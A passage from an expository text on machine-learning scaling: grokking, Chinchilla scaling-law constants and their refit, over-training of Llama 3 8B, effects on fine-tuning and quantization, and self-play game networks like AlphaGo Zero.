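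Grokking is a more extreme delay between learning the training examples and generalizing to new ones. Power and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the equations in an arithmetic table and tested it on the rest. One such table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do the same on the test equations. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, was especially helpful, perhaps because the rule can be represented with smaller parameters than a list of memorized answers. The data and the network's size stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from more training.

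Training large language models for longer in the hope of either effect probably wouldn't help much. Modular division has an exact rule that makes every answer predictable, while ordinary text doesn't. A second fall in loss after thousands of epochs remains possible, because the experiments on repeated text stopped much earlier than the ones on CIFAR-10. Baron and colleagues mostly used 2 to 64 epochs, with a few runs of 128 or 256. But a developer would have to run all those epochs without knowing whether the fall would come, when an ensemble or stronger weight decay brings a measured gain much sooner. Grokking of a single skill is more plausible in a large model. It might hardly change the average loss, so tests of that skill would detect it better.

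### Separating data limits from size limits

Chai and Xiong's comparison with fresh text gives the clearest way to tell whether data or size is responsible for a plateau. Across their main experiments, repeated text raised the loss, compared with the same number of fresh tokens, by about

0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

where N includes the embeddings. The unit is bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text instead of per token. For five epochs on 500 million unique tokens, this comes to about 0.008 for a 50-million-parameter network and 0.07 for a 400-million one. Fresh text would barely help the smaller network, so if it stops improving, its size is the more likely cause. The larger network has much more to gain from fresh text.

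For the same 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. For 1 billion tokens, they predict it at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. In each case, extra compute helps up to that point if it goes into both model size and epochs, but with their recipe any further compute raises the loss, and data becomes the limit.

Part of that shortage is a weakness of the training method. Even the order of the text matters. With the same network and token counts, Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion several times before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match what their improved recipes achieved with 200 million tokens. The standard recipe therefore plateaued well before reaching the lowest loss possible with that text.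 The improved recipes also had a limit on how low the loss could go, and that limit fell as the amount of text grew. Fresh text could lower the loss of a single well-tuned network with 1.4 billion parameters by far more than the 0.04 possible from increasing its size without limit.

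## The Chinchilla experiments and the lowest loss a fixed network can reach

If fresh text is plentiful, the data term in the loss formula can shrink towards zero, so the loss of a fixed network should level off at L₀ + A/N^α. The values of L₀, A and α come from experiments designed to find how large a network a developer should train with a given amount of compute.

### Two rules for spending compute

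Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They concluded that most additional compute should go into making the network larger. In their fit, the best network size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore train a network about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens, and stop well before its loss levelled off. The largest models of the next two years roughly followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

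Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, they trained networks of each size for four different lengths and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained networks of many sizes at each one. The smallest networks did badly because they had too few parameters and the largest because they saw too few tokens, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. Third, they fitted the loss formula to the final losses of all these runs.

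The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 according to the three methods. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each increasing roughly 3.2 times when compute increases ten times. Repeating the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

Part of the disagreement came from Kaplan and colleagues' single learning-rate schedule, but the two studies also trained networks of different sizes. Most of the networks in the later study had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. The best size doesn't follow an exact power of compute, so projections from very small networks differ from projections from larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules at 10²¹ FLOP, where the older rule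 gave a best size of about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gave about 2.9 billion. They trained one network close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

In the larger test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

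Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise copy of the parameters during training. The optimizer and the precise copy together improved the performance of a 680-million-parameter network. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam questions than on the Pile. They had only these two comparable runs at this scale, but Gopher did worse on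 nearly every test despite having four times as many parameters.

### The fitted constants

Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula as

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

with the exponents rounded. The rounding matters because D is so large. With 0.28 instead of the unrounded 0.2849, the data term comes out about 13% too high at 100 billion tokens. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, whose replication is *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file.

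They also fitted the formula again. They read the results of 245 runs off a published chart by converting the colour of each dot into a loss, and left out five runs with very few tokens for their size, which the formula fits badly. The two sets of constants are:

| | L₀ | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

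The original fit was off because the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and one of them later confirmed that this caused the early stop. The early stop also explains why the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a network of Chinchilla's scale. Chinchilla itself was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with the refit and with the other two methods' estimates of about 20.

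The early stop also made the estimates look far too certain. The published interval for the exponent 0.46 ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an independent check, using 115 data points from the chart, that gives an exponent of about 0.50 with an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. The rule that model size and training text should grow together therefore holds up, but the exact ratio is much less certain. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

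The formula with the refitted constants also implies that most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training, since its data term is 0.132 and its size term is 0.050. Chinchilla's terms are nearly balanced, at 0.081 for size and 0.075 for data. The formula predicts that Gopher would have reached a lower loss than Chinchilla if it had trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, which would have taken about four times Chinchilla's compute.

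### A network with 8 billion parameters

The same calculation works for a smaller network trained for much longer. With the refitted constants, the size term of a network with 8 billion parameters is

482.01/(8 × 10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 0.173

The data term is 0.166 after 160 billion tokens, which is 20 per parameter, and 0.032 after 15 trillion. Adding L₀ gives the predicted loss:

| | 160 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | Unlimited fresh data |
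|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 2.14 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Refit | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

In the refit, increasing the training data from 160 billion to 15 trillion tokens takes 94 times as much compute and achieves about four fifths of the improvement that unlimited data could bring. Even with unlimited data, the probability the network typically assigns to the right token would rise only from about 0.116 to 0.137.

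The two fits differ by 0.12 on the final loss. Almost all of that difference comes from L₀, which does not depend on the network. The terms for the network's size are nearly equal, at 0.178 and 0.173.

At 160 billion tokens, doubling the parameters or doubling the training text would lower the loss by about 0.037, so neither is the bottleneck. At 15 trillion tokens, doubling the parameters would lower the loss by the same amount, but doubling the text would lower it by only 0.007. Capacity is then clearly the main limit, although more text still improves the network.

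To minimize training compute, a developer would train a larger network on fewer tokens. According to the refit, a network with 34 billion parameters would match the 15-trillion-token result after about 640 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the compute. (The original constants give 29 billion parameters and two fifths of the compute.) Developers over-train small networks anyway because they take less compute to run. Meta trained a real 8-billion-parameter network, Llama 3 8B, on about 15 trillion tokens.

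### How large a network it can match

The 8-billion-parameter case follows from a general result. At the compute-optimal split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the data term is α/β times the size term. The loss of a compute-optimal network with N parameters is therefore

L_opt(N) = L₀ + (1 + α/β) × A/N^α

A smaller network with n parameters and unlimited fresh data has no data term, so its loss is

L_∞(n) = L₀ + A/n^α

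Setting the two losses equal gives

N/n = (1 + α/β)^(1/α)

L₀, A and B cancel, so the size ratio depends only on the two exponents. It is 10.1 with the original constants and 6.8 with the refitted ones. However long a network trains, it can't match the loss of a compute-optimal network more than about 7 to 10 times its size.

The multiple is this large because adding parameters reduces loss slowly. Since α and β are nearly equal, unlimited data removes about half of a compute-optimal network's loss above L₀. Halving the size term by adding parameters instead would require a network more than seven times as large.

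The largest compute-optimal network whose loss the 8-billion-parameter network could ever match has 55 billion parameters in the refit, or 81 billion with the original constants. Chinchilla has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller network, which would match it after about 56 trillion tokens with the original constants but never with the refitted ones. In both fits, a network of Chinchilla's size trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach a lower loss than the smaller network ever could.

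The multiple stays between 6.3 and 7.4 when either of the refit's exponents moves by one standard error, about 0.02. It changes more depending on which runs are included in the fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five unusual runs, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452, with a much larger standard error, and the multiple fell to about 5.

Kaplan and colleagues derived an earlier version of this result from a formula that has no L₀ and measures training in steps. Under that formula, the most efficient use of compute is to stop training when the loss is about 10% above the level the network would eventually reach. With their exponents, a network trained to convergence matches an efficiently trained one about 3.5 times its size, which is a lower limit than the Chinchilla formula gives, but also a finite one.

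### Whether the two losses fall at different rates

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, use the same comparison to argue that large networks learn parts of the data that small ones never will. They distinguish losses that a smaller network could also reach with more data from losses that it couldn't reach with any amount. In the Chinchilla formula, the multiple derived above is the boundary between the two. With more data, a network can match the loss of a compute-optimal network five times its size, but not that of one twenty times its size.

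In their version of the argument, they give α as 0.46 and β as 0.51 and conclude that loss with unlimited data falls as 1/N^0.46, while compute-optimal loss falls more slowly, as 1/N^0.34. But in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, the loss exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The values 0.46 and 0.51 describe how the best network size and the best amount of text, respectively, grow with compute. They also come from different methods, 0.46 from the fitted formula and 0.51 from the nine fixed budgets.

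The exponent 0.34, which Huang and colleagues assign to compute-optimal training, belongs to the size term, which appears in both L_opt and L_∞, so the two losses, measured above L₀, fall at the same rate and differ by a constant factor of about 2. Given unlimited data, a network with 8 billion parameters and one with 800 billion can therefore each match a compute-optimal network the same number of times their own size. If the rates differed as Huang and colleagues suggest, that multiple would grow by a factor of about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in network size, and extra data would help larger networks more.

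The error doesn't undermine their main claim, because a large enough network can beat a small network's limit as long as α is positive. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that power laws may not hold with unlimited data, and they use this argument mainly to motivate their experiments on rare tasks.

### Beyond the fitted range

A network with 8 billion parameters is well within the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest amount they trained on, and no experiment can train a network on unlimited data.

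Fits that match the available training runs equally well can give very different predictions beyond those runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant formula to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from the Llama 3 project. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the predictions of how much compute a given loss would take differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

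Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard method missed the best achievable fit by 2% to 180%. But better fitting doesn't always remove it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so they didn't test the 7-to-10 multiple. But the multiple depends on the same exponents, so it would be unwise to treat 7 and 10 as firm bounds.

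Bryant and Liu refitted several formulas to a published set of runs that included heavily over-trained networks, with up to about 640 tokens per parameter. They then used each formula to predict the loss of the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was about 3.7% of the loss, or about 0.07 for a network with a loss near 2. That is accurate enough to confirm that returns diminish. But the refit predicts that the 8-billion-parameter network's loss can fall by only another 0.03 after 15 trillion tokens, so the error is too large to tell reliably how close such a network is to its limit. Bryant and Liu's own formula, which predicted these runs better, has the same kind of limit, because only its capacity penalty remains when fresh data and training are unlimited.

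Power laws for loss can also break down, and Kaplan and colleagues noticed that theirs had to. Extended far enough, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed. The two crossed at 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten. If the data term shrinks more slowly in very long training runs than the Chinchilla formula assumes, a small network will need even more text to approach its limit. The limit would change only if the fitted size term or L₀ were also wrong, which is possible because the fit estimates all five constants together.

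The size term is meant to describe the best possible network of a given size, but nobody knows how to find that network, so the fit can only estimate the loss that networks approach when trained in the usual way. The limit of 1.99 or 1.87 for an 8-billion-parameter network is therefore an estimate of its effective capacity with DeepMind's 2022 data and training method. A better method could improve the same network's performance, as distillation did for ResNet-50 and for Kim and colleagues' small language model.

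## Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens

In April 2024, Meta released two language models, Llama 3 8B with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3 70B with 70 billion. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than Hoffmann and colleagues used. That is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 210 for the larger. In its announcement, Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount for the 8B model at about 200 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter.

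For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama team trained networks of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with up to 10²² FLOP each, and found that the best number of training tokens grows as C^0.53, where C is the training compute. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this law gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which is why the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the same law gives about 200 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, about 75 times as many.

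### What log-linear improvement means

According to Meta, both models "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. Improvement is log-linear when every doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score:

score = a + b × log₂ D

Here D is the number of training tokens and b is the gain per doubling. There are about 6.2 doublings between 200 billion and 15 trillion tokens. If each doubling added 2 points, the score would rise by about 12.5 points. The first 2 points would take another 200 billion tokens, and the last 2 would take 7.5 trillion.

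On a chart whose horizontal axis shows doublings of training data, the results form a straight line with no sign of a limit. On an ordinary axis, the same results climb steeply at first and then look almost flat, because the last half of training is only one doubling. An extra token at 15 trillion adds 1/75 as much as one at 200 billion, so the return on each unit of compute becomes very small even though progress per doubling is steady.

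The Chinchilla formula instead predicts that each doubling of the data lowers the loss by less than the one before. Meta may have meant benchmark scores, which needn't improve at the same rate as loss. The Llama team found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, follows an S-shaped curve as the loss on the correct answers falls. On the steep part of that curve, shrinking improvements in loss can still produce steady gains in accuracy, though these can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Meta's claim is weak evidence against the formula, since Meta gave no figures and didn't name the measure.

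### Llama 3 8B against larger models

Meta's model card compares the two Llama 3 models with Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. The scores below are for the models before fine-tuning, and the compute figures come from the 6ND rule.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 63 |
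| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.7 | 53.8 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 79.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 38.1 | 47.0 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 81.3 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 37.9 | 49.8 | 58.4 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.1 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 87.5 | 89.7 |

Llama 3 70B has 8.75 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, and it scored 13 points higher on MMLU and about 20 points higher on the two reasoning tests. Training it took 8.75 times as many FLOP but only about five times as much chip time (6.4 million GPU hours against 1.3 million), so FLOP somewhat overstates the extra resources needed in practice to train the larger model.

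The 8B model's training data ends in March 2023 and the 70B model's in December 2023, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 3* (2024). This difference probably explains little of the gap between the two models. The updated 8B model of July 2024 also had data up to December 2023, according to the model card *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, yet in a later comparison by Meta the old and new 8B models both scored 66.7 on MMLU. In the same comparison, the updated 70B model scored 79.3 and the 405B model 85.2.

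Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used almost the same training compute, but divided it very differently between parameters and tokens. Llama 2 70B got about 26 tokens per parameter, which is close to compute-optimal. Llama 2 70B scored higher on ten of the eleven benchmarks in the model card, although Meta had improved its data by the time it trained Llama 3. Interconnects observed that the MMLU scores of open models largely track their training compute. These two models are only three points apart on MMLU, but Llama 2 70B leads by 9 to 12 points on DROP and TriviaQA.

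Comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 2 7B gives a rough idea of the effect of longer training at nearly the same size. MMLU rose by 21 points and TriviaQA by 6. The extra tokens don't explain all of the improvement, since the Llama team also credits better and more varied data, and the new tokenizer fits about a quarter more English text into each token. Llama 2 13B has nearly twice the parameters of Llama 2 7B but none of these other advantages, and it scored 8 points higher on MMLU and 7.5 higher on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, nearly doubling the parameters therefore helped slightly more than combining better data with about eight times as many tokens.

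The 8B model could still learn quickly from the right text. The Llama team ended the model's training with practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and MATH, a harder set. Its results on held-out problems improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405B model barely improved with the same training. Some of the 8B model's gain may come from learning the style of the questions, but it evidently had room to learn more mathematics than it had from 15 trillion tokens of mostly general text.

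### Spending more on training to make use cheaper

Meta gives cheaper use as its reason for over-training the small models. A rough calculation shows when this pays off.

The 34-billion-parameter network that would match Llama 3 8B by the refitted Chinchilla formula takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train instead of 7.2 × 10²³. In use, at two operations per parameter, it needs an extra

2 × (34 − 8) × 10⁹ = 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

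At that rate, the extra compute needed to run the larger network offsets the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP saved in training after about 11 trillion tokens of use. With the original Chinchilla constants, the matching network would have 29 billion parameters and take 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and its training saving would be offset after about 10 trillion tokens. A widely used model could process that many tokens, but a research prototype probably wouldn't. The 34-billion-parameter network would also take up 68 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 16 gigabytes for the 8B model.

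Developers were still making this trade in 2026. *NEUROGRAF v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes a family of Romanian language models meant partly for cheap local use. The smallest was trained on about 40 times the usual compute-optimal amount of data. Rotaru then fine-tuned the three largest on 178,502 synthetic instruction entries generated by a much bigger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The Llama team had likewise used its 405B model to improve its smaller ones after their main training. Small models can therefore benefit from the compute used to train larger models, as well as from longer training of their own.

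### Five sizes trained on the same text

The Neurograf models also show the effect of size more cleanly than the Llama models do, because Rotaru trained all five on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer. Only a small part of the text repeated.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss (bits per byte) | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 791 | 0.887 | 35.9% |
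| 560 million | 224 | 0.743 | 42.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 86 | 0.666 | 51.6% |
| 3.2 billion | 41 | 0.620 | 61.4% |
| 6 billion | 22 | 0.588 | 65.0% |

The quiz consists of 1,000 four-choice questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, so guessing gives 25%. Rotaru calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, so the models didn't have to follow instructions.

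The losses closely follow

L = 0.4366 + 0.2602/N^0.3047

with N in billions of parameters. This is the Chinchilla formula with the data held constant. The data term is then the same for every network, so the constant 0.4366 contains both that term and the loss of an ideal predictor, and more text could lower it. The size term falls from 0.45 for the smallest network to 0.15 for the largest. Three constants fitted to five points will nearly always fit well, but the exponent is also close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two Chinchilla fits.

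Longer training raised quiz accuracy much less than adding parameters did. The 160-million-parameter model reached 34% to 38% fairly early and stayed there, even though its loss kept falling to the end. Across the family, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, with the largest gain in history (26 points) and the smallest in science and technology (13). On a separate test of simple grammar, the 3.2-billion and 6-billion models scored almost the same. Rotaru concludes that capacity limits factual knowledge once a model has seen enough text, while simple grammar needs far fewer parameters.

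The comparison has some weaknesses. Rotaru trained each model only once, and the quiz scores are uncertain by about three points either way. The smaller models trained with smaller batches and for up to eight times as many steps. The largest model used about 36 times the compute of the smallest, so the table shows how much size helps when data is held constant, not compute. When Rotaru used intermediate checkpoints to compare the models at equal compute, the best size grew as C^0.42, slower than the C^0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Most of those checkpoints came from before the final drop in learning rate, which may have distorted the result.

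### Harm to fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after pre-training and before release, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that long pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse even though it makes the pre-trained model better.

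"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" tested checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, by fine-tuning each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion one and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed about as well as a model pre-trained on half as much text. Fine-tuning on images had a milder effect, because the model kept getting better at the image task while losing some of its older abilities.

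These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore trained networks of 15 to 90 million parameters in a separate run for each length, from 4 to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a network had trained, the more damage the noise did, and beyond some point this damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the harm but limits how much the network can learn from the new data.

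It's unclear whether this affected Llama 3 8B. Pre-training beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, about 2,500 per parameter, harmed OLMo-1B, but a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such harm at 3 trillion, about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B falls between them, at 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its MMLU score rose from 66.6 to 68.4 with fine-tuning, so there was no obvious damage, but we would need to fine-tune a copy with less pre-training to know whether it would have ended up better.

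### Harm from quantization

Over-training makes a model cheaper to use, and so does quantization, which rounds its parameters to fewer bits. Rounding an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 cuts its memory from 16 gigabytes to 4. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the two savings work against each other. The loss added by rounding after training follows

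δ = k × (D^g / N^n) × e^(−P/p)

where P is the number of bits left per parameter and k, g, n and p are positive constants. Since g and n are about equal, the added loss depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits shrinks.

More training text therefore has two effects on the rounded model. It reduces the ordinary data term, B/D^β, and it increases δ. For a given network and number of bits, δ can be written as K × D^g, and the two effects cancel at

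D* = (βB / (gK))^(1/(β + g))

Beyond D* tokens, training makes the rounded model worse while the unrounded one still improves. Rounding to fewer bits raises K and lowers D*, while using a larger network lowers K and raises D*. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the parameters, so rounding destroys more of it.

They measured this on networks of 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B is more than 36 times the size of the largest, and its ratio of tokens to parameters is about twice the highest they tested, so their constants can't reliably predict how much rounding would harm it. A later experiment supports the general effect only in an extreme case. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) quantized small OLMo-style networks that they had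 trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. A 4-million-parameter network did worse after rounding if it had trained on 128 billion tokens, or 32,000 per parameter, than if it had trained on fewer. Among larger networks, those with lower loss before rounding mostly had lower loss after it.

### Small networks that get worse during training

In some very small models, the loss itself starts to rise late in pre-training, before any fine-tuning or rounding. This happens in models with up to 160 million parameters in Pythia, a family of open research models. Earlier researchers attributed the rise to the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the affected models, this layer's effective rank falls, which roughly means that it uses fewer independent directions to distinguish tokens.

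Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training an OLMo network with the same 14 million parameters and the same settings as Pythia-14M. The designs differed only in that Pythia computes the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, while OLMo computes them one after the other. Pythia-14M got worse near the end of training, just as its effective rank dropped sharply. Neither happened to OLMo-14M. Another OLMo-14M, trained on less text with smaller batches, ended with a very low effective rank but no rise in loss.

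So neither small size nor a low effective rank is enough to cause the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect Pythia's side-by-side design and also found unusually large values in its last layer, but they do not establish the cause. Lack of capacity can't explain why the loss rises, because Pythia-14M reached a lower loss earlier in the same run with the same number of parameters.

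## Game-playing networks that generate their own training data

Llama 3 8B learned from a large but finite collection of text. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself makes its own examples, so its developers can train a network of fixed size on fresh data for as long as they like. If the network then stops improving, it may have reached its capacity or perfect play, or the training method may have stalled, but it hasn't simply run out of data.

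### How self-play training works

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have turned out well so far and rarely tried moves with a high p. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the running average of every move along the line. After the search, the share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

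The program picks a move according to π and plays on until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, which the program records as z, either 1 or −1. Each position in the game becomes a training example, and training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ πᵢ × ln pᵢ + c × (sum of squared parameters)

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third is weight decay. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating the training games.

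Training a network on the results of its own search is a form of distillation, with the search as the teacher. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a new target. The cycle can stall if the search no longer improves on the network's choices, or if the network fails to learn to reproduce what the search finds.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero from random parameters. The smaller network had 20 blocks, most of them pairs of convolutional layers, which works out to about 23 million parameters. It trained for about 3 days on 4.9 million games, in 700,000 steps of 2,048 positions each. The larger network had 40 blocks, or about 46 million parameters, and trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, in 3.1 million steps. If a game lasts about 200 moves, each position was used less than twice on average.

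Go programs are compared by Elo rating, in which a lead of d points means an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The smaller AlphaGo Zero network overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The larger network reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a version that also learned from human games. A 200-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to an expected win rate of about 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

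Silver and colleagues plotted the final rating of the smaller, 20-block network but didn't give the number. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, describe the curves of AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero as having "long tails with minimal improvement". This doesn't show that the 20-block network had reached the limit of its capacity, because the training program cut the learning rate to a tenth after 400,000 steps and again after 600,000, and smaller weight updates alone can make a curve look flat.

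The larger run doesn't settle the question either, because it both doubled the network's size and used six times as many games, for roughly 12 times the compute. Silver and colleagues report no 40-day run of the smaller network. They did show that more parameters don't always help. When they trained several designs on the same games, a network that shared its layers between p and v played about 600 points better than two separate networks with nearly twice as many parameters in total. Part of that gain came from faster evaluation, but they mainly credit the shared layers.

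### Power laws in smaller games

Training hundreds of Go networks would be very expensive, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full board. Smaller games avoid both problems.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from one layer with a single unit to eight layers with 1,024 units each. In each run, the network's rating started at the level of random play, rose, and levelled off. The best networks played as well as a program that plays perfectly.

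Jones then found the highest rating any network reached with each amount of training compute. Until play was perfect, ten times the compute added about 500 rating points, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70% of the time (Jones rounds this to two thirds). Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Neumann and Gros separated the effect of size from that of compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They trained each network six times, with layers of 4 to 256 units. If r is a player's rating, its playing strength γ is defined by

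r = 400 × log₁₀ γ

A power law γ ∝ N^α therefore means that ten times as many parameters add 400α points. They found:

| | Connect Four | Pentago | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size, after long training | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 350 |
| Exponent for compute, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 220 |
| Exponent for best size as compute grows | 0.62 | 0.63 | – |

The last row follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with size and as C^0.55 with compute, the best size must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about four times as large. Jones's results imply a compute exponent of about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros don't know why theirs is so much lower.

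With more training steps, the ratings for each network size approached a limit. For the largest Connect Four networks, this limit was perfect play, since they came within 10 points of a program that solves the game. Smaller networks levelled off at lower ratings than larger ones trained in the same way, so size limited their performance with this training method. However, Neumann and Gros deliberately tuned very little and used the same learning rate for every network.

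Neumann and Gros also compared published game programs with their line for the best network size at a given amount of training compute. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks much smaller than the size the line gives. If the law holds for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better with the same training compute. They acknowledge that this is a large extrapolation from small, fully connected networks to convolutional ones playing much more complicated games.

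### Search during play as a substitute for training

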